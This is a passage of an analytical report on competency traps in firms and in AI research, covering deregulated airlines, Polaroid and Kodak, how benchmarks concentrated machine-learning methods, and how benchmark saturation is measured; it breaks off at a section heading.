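In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) looked for the whole sequence from success to repetition to decline. They picked two US industries whose rules had changed abruptly. The government controlled entry and prices for airlines until 1978 and for trucking until 1980. After that, price competition increased, and methods that had worked under regulation could hurt a firm. Airlines, for instance, could now route passengers through hubs or offer a cheap service with few extras.

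The researchers followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before and five years after deregulation. They measured success by return on sales (profit as a share of revenue) compared with the industry median. They measured persistence by how little each of a set of operating ratios varied in the five years after deregulation. These ratios included marketing expenses per mile for airlines and average load for truckers.

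They also ran an experiment in which 168 business students each managed a simulated mobile phone company for 13 years of game time. For the first eight years, a company could grow by entering new markets and spending heavily on sales staff and advertising. The researchers gave randomly chosen students detailed tips on this strategy at the start, so that some would be more successful than others. After the eighth year, the government opened the regions to competition, growth slowed, and price cuts and alliances became the best strategies.

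The table gives the main correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column, calculated for this report from the published correlations, shows the link that remains after removing the part that past success could explain.

| Group | Number | Past success and persistence | Persistence and later change in results | The same, with past success held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 25 | 0.68 | −0.39 | −0.21 |
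| Trucking companies | 125 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Students | 168 | 0.34 | −0.73 | −0.72 |

In all three groups, those who had done well changed less, and those who changed less did worse afterwards. The paper's analysis allows for size, range of business and changes of chief executive. It finds a strong link between persistence and decline among the airlines and a borderline one among the truckers.

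The last column suggests that the evidence from real firms for a harmful effect is weaker than this. Profits fluctuate, so a company that has had five unusually good years will probably do worse in the next five, whatever it does. Successful companies also changed less, so persistence can look harmful only because it coincides with a decline that would have happened anyway. This explains nearly all of the link between persistence and worse performance among the trucking companies. About half of the link remains among the airlines, but a sample of 25 companies is too small to support a firm conclusion.

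The measure of persistence is also flawed. A company that changed everything in the first months after deregulation and then held steady would count as persistent, because its ratios varied little over the following years. Large airlines scored much higher on persistence than small ones, perhaps because they were slower to change or because the ratios of a large company naturally fluctuate less.

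The experiment avoids most of these problems and gives some idea of what people were thinking. The students generally noticed that the rules had changed, but this didn't affect how much they persisted. The successful students had more confidence in the old strategy. They asked for as much information as the others, but less of it from executives who had previously questioned their company's decisions.

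They also set themselves higher goals, and students with higher goals kept to the old strategy more. Levinthal and March had suggested that rapidly rising expectations could break a competency trap, but in the game, higher goals gave students a reason to push harder on whatever had worked before. A lab that responds to a rival's higher score by putting more people on its existing approach would be doing the same.

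One weakness of the experiment is that the successful students did well because they had received more advice in favour of the early strategy, and they may have stuck to it because they trusted that advice. The experiment also did not require any practice, since cutting prices works at once in the game and a student who tried it would not have had to get through a bad period first. The experiment is good evidence that people persist too long after a change, but it leaves out the slow learning that makes a competency trap hard to escape.

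Confidence causes more trouble when results are hard to judge. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, studied mergers between US banks, where managers often can't tell whether an earlier deal went well and may treat the number of deals they have done as a sign of skill. The better managers thought their earlier acquisitions had gone, the worse the next one performed. A run of good results tends to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway, so Zollo added a stricter test and found that the mismatch grew with experience.

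The mismatch was smaller at banks that had made more varied acquisitions and had systematically written down what they learned. This complicates the finding from photography firms, where documenting processes went along with less exploration. Writing things down may help people see how good they are at a task but also make them less likely to try a different one.

### Polaroid, Kodak and the path not taken

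The best-known evidence for these traps comes from individual companies. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras, during the shift to digital imaging. Polaroid developed digital skills, although theories of inertia had mostly blamed organizations' tendency to search close to what they already know. But it kept its old business model of selling cameras to create demand for film, which digital cameras don't need.

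Polaroid's engineers escaped one trap by learning the new technology, but its managers stayed in another because they judged the results by beliefs formed in the old business. The same could happen at a lab that adopted new methods but kept its old tests.

A single case can reveal a mechanism like this one, but not how common it is. Researchers also chose to study Polaroid and Kodak after the digital shift had begun to hurt them. Vinokurova (2023) observes in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* that Kodak has become the standard example of a dominant company that failed to make a transition, and that most accounts attribute this to inertia.

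Suppose that 100 companies keep an old technology, 100 switch to a new one, and 30 in each group fail. Keeping the old technology made no difference to the failure rate. But someone who collected famous failures among the companies that kept it could still write a convincing history of each, with managers who ignored warnings and engineers who loved the old product. The 70 companies that kept it and survived would probably have had managers who ignored warnings too, but few people write books about such companies.

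*Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* tries to correct the imbalance toward failed firms with case studies of established firms that survived a technological threat. It notes that researchers have seldom applied the usual theories to such firms. Including them helps, but choosing cases because they succeeded creates the opposite bias. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to choose firms at the start of a transition, before anyone knew how they would fare.

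Companies choose which kinds of experience they gain. The Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know* describes research by Charlotte Ren and colleagues on aircraft projects launched around the world between 1944 and 2000. A manufacturer could develop a new aircraft alone, develop it with a partner, or license a design. Firms tended to repeat the approach that suited the abilities they already had, so an experienced firm might do well mostly because of those abilities rather than practice.

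Ren sees this as further evidence of a competency trap, because firms that repeat past successes narrow their options and may miss something better. The worry is reasonable, but a firm that has correctly identified its strengths would behave the same way. To distinguish a trap from good judgment, researchers would need to know how the same aircraft would have turned out under a different arrangement.

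### When sticking to a specialty pays

Stuart had found that older firms fall behind the newest work. In *How Organizational Aging Affects Innovation*, an essay for strategy+business, he drew on this finding to argue that established firms often have good reason not to rush into new technology. Older companies are good at developing and selling what they have, he wrote, so they can often let start-ups take the risks and then buy or copy what works.

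One of his examples is online grocery shopping. Webvan, a start-up, spent $1.2 billion building a delivery service and went out of business in 2001. Royal Ahold, an established supermarket group, waited until 2000 to buy a rival service, Peapod, for less than a tenth of Webvan's lifetime losses. In the pharmaceutical industry, start-ups pioneered combinatorial chemistry, a computerized way of searching for new drugs. Large companies were slow to adopt it, partly because their own chemists felt threatened, but Eli Lilly caught up by buying one of the pioneers in 1994.

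These are hand-picked successes, so they have the same weakness as the story of Kodak. They do show that a company can buy a better method it has no experience with, if someone else has developed the method and is willing to sell it. The strategy fails if every company waits for another to develop the method, which is the public-good problem Levinthal and March described.

Barnett found that organizations that survive competition become stronger, but only in the markets where they survived. Their managers may expect the same experience to help them in other markets, where it is more likely to hurt. On this view, exploring more is not a simple remedy for successful firms, because they can go wrong by entering new markets with too much confidence as well as by staying where they are.

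### Separate units for exploring

Benner and Tushman recommend that a company explore and exploit at the same time in separate units, which they call ambidexterity. One unit improves existing products under tight process control. Another works on new technology without those controls, and senior managers connect the two where each can use what the other has. In the earlier example, the second unit could keep practising method B while B scores 40, because nobody would compare it with method A every month.

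Other researchers have proposed that a company could instead switch between exploring and exploiting, mix the two throughout the organization, or set up the exploratory unit as an independent business. Benner and Tushman now think separation matters most early on, while the new work is easy to crowd out. Once managers and customers are convinced of its value, they think the company can bring it back into the main organization.

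By 2015, hundreds of empirical papers had addressed the problem. Benner and Tushman interpret the evidence as showing that firms able to do both tend to perform better, citing a 2013 meta-analysis (which pools the results of earlier studies) by Junni and colleagues. They add that the benefit is greater when it is uncertain which products will succeed.

This evidence supports ambidexterity but doesn't show that it causes success. A profitable company can afford to run a second unit, so the success may have come before the ambidexterity. Surveys of existing firms may also miss those that tried the arrangement and collapsed. Benner and Tushman helped popularize the idea, so they have a stake in the results.

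Separation can also fail when the new work has to rejoin the old. Stuart cites Xerox, which for years failed to profit from the graphical user interface and the laser printer that its Palo Alto research centre had developed. Benner and Tushman agree that structure is not enough and that senior managers must be able to handle the conflicting demands. An AI lab would get little from a separate exploratory team if every idea still had to beat the main team's benchmark scores before the lab adopted it.

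### How far this applies to AI labs

AI labs get feedback much faster than airlines, which wait years to learn whether a new route network is profitable. This should help labs abandon an outdated training recipe, but the students in the phone game persisted with their old strategies even though they got results after every round. Fast feedback could even make matters worse if it covers only some of a lab's work. Benner's argument implies that coding ability, which a lab can score at once, will crowd out qualities that take months of use to judge. Zollo's results suggest that labs will be most overconfident about those slower-to-judge qualities.

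The small number of leading AI labs makes the theory harder to test. Twenty-five airlines were already too few to separate the effect of persistence from ordinary fluctuations in profit, and there are fewer frontier labs than that. Researchers will have to compare papers, models or projects instead of companies. There are many more of these, but a paper or a model lacks the history of practice that a firm has.

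Researchers often move between AI labs and take their skills with them, so a lab can hire people who have already been through the slow early stage of learning a method, much as Eli Lilly bought a company that had already done so. In March's model, moderate turnover helps an organization whose members learn fast, but only if the newcomers think differently. A researcher hired from a rival that uses the same benchmarks may bring new techniques but have the same idea of what counts as progress.

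A very large budget lets a lab support several methods at once through their bad early periods, but doesn't guarantee that it will. After deregulation, larger airlines and trucking companies changed their strategies less than smaller ones did, and Polaroid had enough money to build digital skills but then failed to use them well. A lab can also spend its whole budget on scaling up its current method.

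The speed of change in AI could make labs more or less prone to competency traps. Audia and colleagues studied industries that went through one abrupt change, and warned that their findings might not apply to high-technology industries where change is continuous. If old experience harms AI labs as it harmed Illinois banks, their experience could become harmful within a year or two. But a lab that has to replace its methods every few months gets regular practice at doing so, which airlines did not get during 40 years of regulation.

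Benner and Tushman themselves doubt that theories based on self-contained firms still describe innovation well. They argue that cheap computing and communication have moved much of innovation into open communities, and that researchers risk "knowing more and more about a type of innovation that is being displaced". These theories may also describe AI labs poorly, because the labs draw on published papers and open models.

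## Evidence from the publication record on research directions

Researchers studying AI can count tens of thousands of papers, whereas the study of deregulated airlines covered only 25 companies. Each paper has a date, authors and a method, so researchers can use the record to check whether research narrowed as benchmarks spread. The cause of any narrowing is much harder to identify, because computing power, corporate money and the real advantages of one method all grew in the same years.

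### The speech-recognition contests

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) traced how benchmarks took hold in AI. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and counted papers.

Until the late 1980s, the leading AI groups worked on symbolic systems, which manipulate facts and rules that people have written down. Their main US funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gave large grants with few conditions to a handful of leading researchers. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched how confident each speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted. Rival schools disagreed about what a good theory of intelligence would look like, and no result could settle their disputes. When commercial expert systems failed to perform as promised, much of the funding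 disappeared.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard. The team with the most correct words would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987. The only two entrants were Carnegie Mellon University, with a rule-based system, and BBN Technologies, a research company, with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns probabilities from recorded speech. BBN won narrowly, which could have been luck. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model beat the rule-based one decisively.

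Hidden Markov models had been around since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry. Computers had also been too slow, and digital data too scarce, to train them well. The contest moved researchers away from the most prestigious method. It is an early case of a benchmark helping a field out of something like a competency trap, but it worked only because hidden Markov models were already good enough to win. A contest held 15 years earlier, on much slower computers, might well have confirmed the linguists' opinion.

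Contests soon spread to computer vision and text search, but for about 25 years no single method dominated AI. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines from the mid-1990s, and another family of Bayesian models in the 2000s. Koch and Peterson give two reasons for this variety. Data and computing power were so limited that several methods scored about equally well, and reviewers also valued qualities besides accuracy, such as mathematical theory or how easy a model was to understand. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables listing only accuracy later replaced most of these plots.

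### ImageNet and the rise of deep learning

The variety ended soon after the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to recognize the objects in photographs. The winner, AlexNet, was a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and eight hidden layers instead of three. Its makers could train a network this large because they used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games, and had 1.3 million labelled pictures from ImageNet.

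Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches, and estimated how many papers on each appeared over time. The number of papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

Koch and Peterson count flat output as a decline because the field was growing exponentially. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers a year on older methods while the field grows from 5,000 papers a year to 20,000. The older methods' share falls from 20% to 5% because nearly all the newcomers work on other methods, although as many people as before may still be working on the older ones.

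In a competency trap, the number of papers matters as well as their share, and 1,000 papers a year still gives researchers a lot of practice with the older methods. But deep learning would be improving too, and with most newcomers working on it, the older methods might never catch up. The flat counts are good evidence that AI research became concentrated, but not that researchers stopped developing the alternatives. Keywords also can't separate papers that improve a method from papers that only use it.

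The interviews give a reason for the concentration. When researchers judge a paper by whether it beats the best existing score, the safest choice is to make a small change to the best existing method. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

This seems to contradict March's calculation that a contest for first place rewards risk. The two are consistent if first place is easy to win. A paper can claim the best score on one of many datasets by a small margin, so a researcher can win with a reliable small improvement rather than an exceptional result.

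A later version of the history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks excelled at it. The networks were also hard to understand, which made it harder to judge them by anything but their scores. On this account, a field can lose its other ways of judging work without anyone deciding to give them up.

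### Researchers who kept to their earlier work

If deep learning made older skills less valuable, researchers who kept relying on them should have done worse. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) tested this using March's distinction between exploitation and exploration. They identified 5,359 researchers who published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences from 2003 to 2022.

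Bao and colleagues measure persistence by how closely a researcher's papers in one year resemble that person's earlier papers. A language model trained on scientific text turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so papers with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing a few papers with many tends to lower the similarity, so they drew random samples from the larger group to match the size of the smaller one, repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages about 41. Someone who applies deep learning to a problem they used to study with other methods counts as having changed direction.

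They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year, so that 50 is the middle and 100 the top. Leaving out the details of the controls, their model is

impact = b₁ × persistence + b₂ × persistence × (1 if after the shift, otherwise 0) + controls + a_i + g_t + error

The term a_i gives each researcher a separate baseline, and g_t does the same for each year. With these "fixed effects", the model mostly compares a researcher's more persistent years with their less persistent ones. A talented person who is always highly cited, or a year in which everyone changed topic, should not distort the result. The model also controls for the researcher's results in the previous year and the number, standing and familiarity of their co-authors.

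Before deep learning took off, persistence had almost no link with impact. Afterwards, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with a drop of about 1.8 citation percentiles but about 0.28 more papers a year. The drop was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to about 2.8 percentiles by 2022, which is consistent with old expertise gradually losing its value. Bao and colleagues found no sign that persistent and flexible researchers were already diverging before 2013.

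The effect is small. All the measured factors together explain about 3% of the variation in impact, and persistence alone explains about 0.4%. A researcher who went from 30 to 60 on the persistence scale, a large change, would drop by only about five percentiles in impact. The main estimate uses 2,739 of the original 5,359 researchers, because it requires repeated publication at these conferences.

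Bao and colleagues ran many checks, some of which weaken the result. The table shows the change in citation percentile associated with ten more points of persistence after the shift, compared with before. A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if no link existed.

| Version of the analysis | Change in percentile | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −1.8 | below 0.001 |
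| Adding papers from ICLR, a newer deep-learning conference | −1.5 | 0.002 |
| As above, allowing for topics gaining or losing popularity | −1.5 | 0.003 |
| As above, ranking citations only against papers on the same topic | −1.2 | 0.011 |
| Researchers who left keep their earlier impact | −1.9 | below 0.001 |
| Researchers who left have zero impact | +0.5 | 0.26 |
| Persistence now, impact two years later | −0.4 | 0.58 |

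Ranking papers only against others on the same topic removes about a fifth of the penalty, so changes in fashion explain only part of why persistent researchers were cited less. Departures are a bigger worry, because the number of researchers with usable data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. The penalty disappears under the assumption that everyone who left had no impact afterwards. That assumption is extreme, and Bao and colleagues found that people left mainly because they had published little, not because they were especially persistent or flexible. The two-year test is also weak evidence against the penalty, because about two-thirds of the data had to be dropped.

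Bao and colleagues also paired 926 persistent researchers with 926 flexible ones who had looked similar before 2013. The persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year, and their impact was about one percentile lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The link between persistence and lower impact therefore holds fairly well when the measure changes but less well when the study design changes, and Bao and colleagues don't present it as proof of cause.

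Researchers who had recently published a lot were the least likely to change direction. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, and ten more percentiles of impact with only 0.15 points. Successful airlines were also found to change less, but persistence here was mostly related to the quantity of work rather than its reception. Part of the link between quantity and persistence may come from how persistence is measured. Two large groups of papers by the same person will often look more alike than two single papers, because averaging smooths out the differences. Matching the sizes of the two groups doesn't remove this effect.

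It is also unclear whether persistence was a mistake. Bao and colleagues multiplied each researcher's number of papers by their citation percentile and found that the product rose with persistence, even though persistent researchers got less attention per paper. Researchers who moved furthest from their old work had the best chance of an outstanding year. Some of those who persisted may have made a reasonable trade-off between writing many papers and writing influential ones, rather than being caught in a competency trap.

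### Topics, companies and datasets

Methods can become less varied while topics become more varied, because researchers may apply a single method to more and more subjects. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) measured topics by using an algorithm to find words that tend to occur together in AI papers posted online up to August 2020. After removing generic groups of words, they had 557 topics.

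One of their measures of diversity was Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of research devoted to topic i. Four equally popular topics give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, entropy falls to about 1.4 bits. A second measure also took account of how different the topics were, so that a field divided between robotics and law would count as more diverse than one divided between two kinds of image recognition. A third looked only at the differences between topics and ignored their popularity.

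On the two measures that used popularity, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The range of subjects thus broadened in the first years of the deep-learning boom, while methods became more concentrated by Koch and Peterson's counts. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other topic models and another definition of AI, they usually found the same rise and levelling off, sometimes with a decline at the end.

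The study also compared research involving companies with other research, using random samples of equal size. Company research was narrower on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of GPUs, and relatively less on symbolic methods, health and the ethics of AI. This is the most direct comparison of company papers with other research, but it provides little evidence about benchmarks, because a company that sells advertising would probably study advertising even without them.

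The difference was also less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organizations and allowed for how much each published. In the simpler form of their model, companies were clearly narrower on only two of the nine versions of the diversity measures they tried. The narrowest organizations included universities such as MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, as well as Google and Microsoft. Size and prestige may be linked to narrowness as strongly as private ownership is, although these universities also work closely with companies.

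*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI papers into 150 topics and finds that inequality between them fell until about 2012 and then rose. Klinger and colleagues found almost the reverse for the years just after 2012. Both results could be right for their own data, since a model with 150 broad topics may combine subjects that a model with 557 would keep apart.

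*Paper Espresso* (2026) reports that between 19 and 408 new topics appear each month and that entropy has stayed around 7.9 bits, which is equivalent to about 240 equally popular topics. That figure must come from unmerged labels, because merging similar labels leaves only 15 to 20 groups, which could have an entropy of at most 4.3 bits. Some of the unmerged labels are different names for the same thing, so the high entropy is weaker evidence against narrowing than it appears. After merging, the five most common topics cover more than 56% of the papers, with large language models first.

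*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how different papers are from one another by comparing the words and technical terms they use. Diversity has barely changed in physics and mathematics, while computer science is converging on deep learning and generative AI. The paper also shows that a drop in measured diversity can partly reflect changes in format rather than subject. Diversity in the health and life sciences seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but much of the drop disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases.

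AI research topics have kept changing. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025, reports growth in work on safety, on AI agents and on reasoning that combines text with images or other media. This growth shows that the field was not simply stuck, but researchers could still be using a single underlying method and a single way of judging results across the new subjects.

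The evidence of concentration is clearer for datasets than for topics. In an interview with AIhub, Koch described a 2021 study in which he and colleagues counted how often machine-learning researchers used datasets from about 400 institutions. Datasets from about 12 of them, or 3%, accounted for at least half of all use. Many researchers also used datasets that others had made for a different task. A borrowed dataset may represent the new problem poorly, and any method that happens to suit it gains an advantage.

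These studies can measure only what researchers publish. Koch and Peterson note that leading corporate labs such as OpenAI only occasionally submit papers for publication. The publication record would look the same whether a lab was privately exploring many unusual methods or hardly any.

### Ideas that need time to become useful

*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument that benchmarks cause AI research to miss important ideas. It borrows the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose becoming useful for another. For instance, small jaw bones in early reptile-like ancestors of mammals later became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become useful for a new purpose, if somebody keeps them alive until then.

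Several technologies used in AI today were first developed for other purposes. GPUs were built for graphics and later used for neural networks. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors. U-Net, a network designed to analyse medical images, later became the core of programs that generate pictures. Nobody could have written a benchmark for these later uses in advance, because nobody knew what they would be.

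Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make it harder for such ideas to survive. This is very close to a competency trap, because a new approach is compared on the usual tests with a method that already has years of tuned settings, training recipes, software and hardware behind it. Developers of the new approach have to rebuild much of this to make the comparison fair.

Lotfi and colleagues' main example is machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. Neural translation outscored them on benchmarks once computing power, data and training methods had matured. They concede that benchmarks did eventually show which method was better, and claim only that benchmarks can delay such a shift.

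The example doesn't show how much of the delay benchmarks caused. If neural translation needed computers that did not exist in 1997, more patient reviewers would not have made it work much sooner. Lotfi and colleagues also draw all their examples from ideas that eventually succeeded, so the examples have the same weakness as the hand-picked stories of Polaroid and Kodak. The researchers accept that they can't identify the ideas AI has lost, and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential.

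One of their examples even counts against their argument, because it shows that reviewers have at least sometimes been willing to accept a paper without better scores. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, did not claim to produce better samples than existing methods. A reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

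Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but add other routes to success. A conference could rank papers separately by novelty and performance, and accept the best from each list. It could choose partly by lottery among papers of nearly equal quality, so that reviewers taking the same shortcut don't all reject the same kind of work. It could also look more closely at papers that reviewers strongly disagree about. They also propose long-term funding, venues for work that can't yet be compared by score, and training that teaches researchers to question how their field judges success. They think these changes matter most for safety, where they argue that the criteria themselves are unsettled.

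Protected work would get support for a limited time, and then its results would be reviewed. Without the time limit, losses on ideas that never improve would keep growing. Accepting a paper for its novelty is only a first step, because publication alone doesn't give a new method the years of tuning its rival has had.

Lotfi and colleagues support their proposals mainly with analogies and results from other settings. Some research funding is already awarded by lottery, and some search algorithms work better when they reward novelty as well as progress. Neither example shows that an AI conference with two rankings would produce better research. They also argue that if they are wrong, the only harm is some inefficiency. That is true if conferences and funders set aside a small share of their resources, but less so if the share is large.

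### How benchmarks opened the field

The history also supports the opposite conclusion, that benchmarks are one of the best ways to get a field out of a trap. Before 1987, AI researchers advanced largely by impressing one another and their funders. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in symbolic AI, recalled that the students of a few famous researchers were "in" and other people were out. A method the leaders considered crude had little chance, however well it worked. The speech contests let researchers win with such a method without first persuading the people whose expertise it threatened.

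In 2012, many machine-learning researchers regarded neural networks as impractical and theoretically inelegant, according to Bao and colleagues. But anyone could see that AlexNet made far fewer mistakes. If its acceptance had depended on the taste of established experts, it might have faced years of argument. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun later made the general case in a debate about whether deep learning had become a kind of alchemy. He compared sticking to methods because they have a good theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light.

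Benchmarks probably also made it easier for established researchers to change their minds. Bao and colleagues found that the topics at ICML and NeurIPS steadily converged with those at ICLR, which deep-learning researchers had founded in 2013. Only 65 of the 5,359 established researchers submitted papers to the first ICLR, but they contributed to 77% of the papers it accepted. Researchers from the older conferences thus led much of the change, and those conferences followed within a few years. This pattern doesn't fit a competency trap, in which experts stick with what they already know.

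The concentrated field that resulted has also been very productive. Despite their worries, Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up much of their freedom to choose their own goals, and largely because they did. Neural networks learned to recognize tumours, beat the best Go players and predict the shapes of proteins, and general-purpose language models grew out of work on narrow commercial tasks. AI is a serious counterexample to sociologists' long-held belief that a science needs free exploration to make major advances. The Max Planck essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts many of the ethical and scientific objections to benchmarks but calls their success in driving progress undeniable.

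Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks selected deep learning but did not create it. Neural networks were available to win the 2012 competition only because a few researchers had kept working on them through decades of low interest. On this view, AI research has been using up old ideas without replacing them. This is a good argument for continuing some exploration, but much of the neural network research took place after 1987, which shows that exploration survived under benchmarks.

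In both 1987 and 2012, however, the new method was already good enough to win when it was tested. A method that needed five more years of work would have lost, and the result would have looked just as objective. Contests that help researchers replace one entrenched method can therefore also make the next one harder to replace.

### Benchmarks, computing power, money and merit

The timing suggests that benchmarks alone did not narrow the field. Researchers had used them for 25 years before deep learning took over, and several families of methods had flourished throughout that period. Then, around 2012, GPUs and very large datasets became available, and deep learning could make much more use of them than other methods could. AlexNet's similarity to a network from 1989 is strong evidence that computing power and data mattered more than any new idea.

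Corporate money then strengthened the trend. Google, Facebook and other companies already had the data and computers that deep learning required, and a business reason to want better predictions. Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, compared with just over $6 billion by the US government. Companies that can buy a dependable improvement by building a larger model have a reason to do so even without published rankings. But corporate papers can't account for all the growth. Klinger and colleagues found that the share of AI papers involving the 15 most active companies fell from about 25% in 2015–2019 to just under 20% in early 2020, because everyone else was publishing more.

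Deep learning may also have become dominant because it was better. It was more accurate in vision, speech and language, and it is sensible for a field to specialize in its best method. Koch and Peterson answer that older methods were easier to explain and needed less data and electricity. Those advantages are a reason to keep older methods for some purposes, but they don't make them better overall. Whether deep learning was the inferior choice depends on how much weight people give to these other qualities, which publication counts don't measure.

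Benchmarks most likely made the change faster and more complete. They showed everyone at the same time that deep learning was more accurate, and they encouraged researchers to treat accuracy as the most important quality. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that older topics declined at the leading conferences before they declined across a set of almost 580,000 machine-learning papers from all sources. According to Koch and Peterson, a top benchmark score had become nearly a requirement for acceptance at those conferences. But researchers at leading conferences probably also had more money and better computers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of benchmarks.

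None of these studies compares areas of AI that had similar computing power and funding but adopted benchmarks at different times, which would be a better test. If benchmarks narrow research, the range of methods should shrink after each area adopts them, and shrink more where reviewers rely more on scores.

The record also lacks a clear example of a better method that AI researchers are now neglecting. The best historical candidate is the neural network, which scored worse than support vector machines in the late 1990s and early 2000s but later overtook them. Researchers who judged neural networks by those scores were wrong about the method's potential. The scores were low partly because few people had mastered the trial and error needed to train a network, but mostly because the networks were too small and researchers lacked computers and data that more practice would not have supplied.

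## Measurements of benchmark saturation

The speech contests and ImageNet could draw researchers to new methods because their scores showed large differences between entries. Many current benchmarks no longer show such differences. As models improve, the best ones score close together near the top of the scale, and a gain of a point or two is weak evidence of which model is better. Researchers call this saturation. It matters for the competency trap because a saturated benchmark can't reward a lab for further refining its usual method.

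### How to measure saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the highest level the benchmark allows. They call it stagnant if the scores fail to separate the models but are not near that ceiling. The definition of saturation does not depend on human performance, because models that all beat people at a task may still differ measurably from one another.

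Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. A score is an average over a limited number of questions, so a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score. If s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, written as fractions, and m is the effective number of questions, then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

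saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score (R = 0) and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

Unusually, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Suppose the top model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-ranked model scores 90%. The standard error is then 7.2 percentage points, R is 0.28, and the index is 0.93, which is very high. If m were 1,000 instead, the standard error would be 1.3 points, R would be 1.56, and the index would be 0.09, which is low.

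Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever register as saturated. The square root is a practical compromise and doesn't follow from sampling theory. Some discount is defensible because leaderboards use different prompts and graders, and extra questions don't remove that noise. But the formula treats the two scores as independent. Models tend to fail the same questions, which makes the gap between their scores more reliable than the formula implies.

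The choice hardly affects the benchmarks' ranking by saturation, but it greatly affects how saturated they look. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full count, the new ranking of the 60 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one, but only 11 benchmarks stayed in the same category. Fourteen stayed in the same category when the researchers ignored test size, and 29 did when they used the top three models instead of the top five.

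They report that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category. The table shows larger moves for some of their five example benchmarks. The last column gives the index recalculated from their published figures, counting every question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with every question counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
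| Math-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77, high | below 0.001, very low |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55, moderate | below 0.001, very low |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22, low | below 0.001, very low |

The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

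### Which benchmarks saturate

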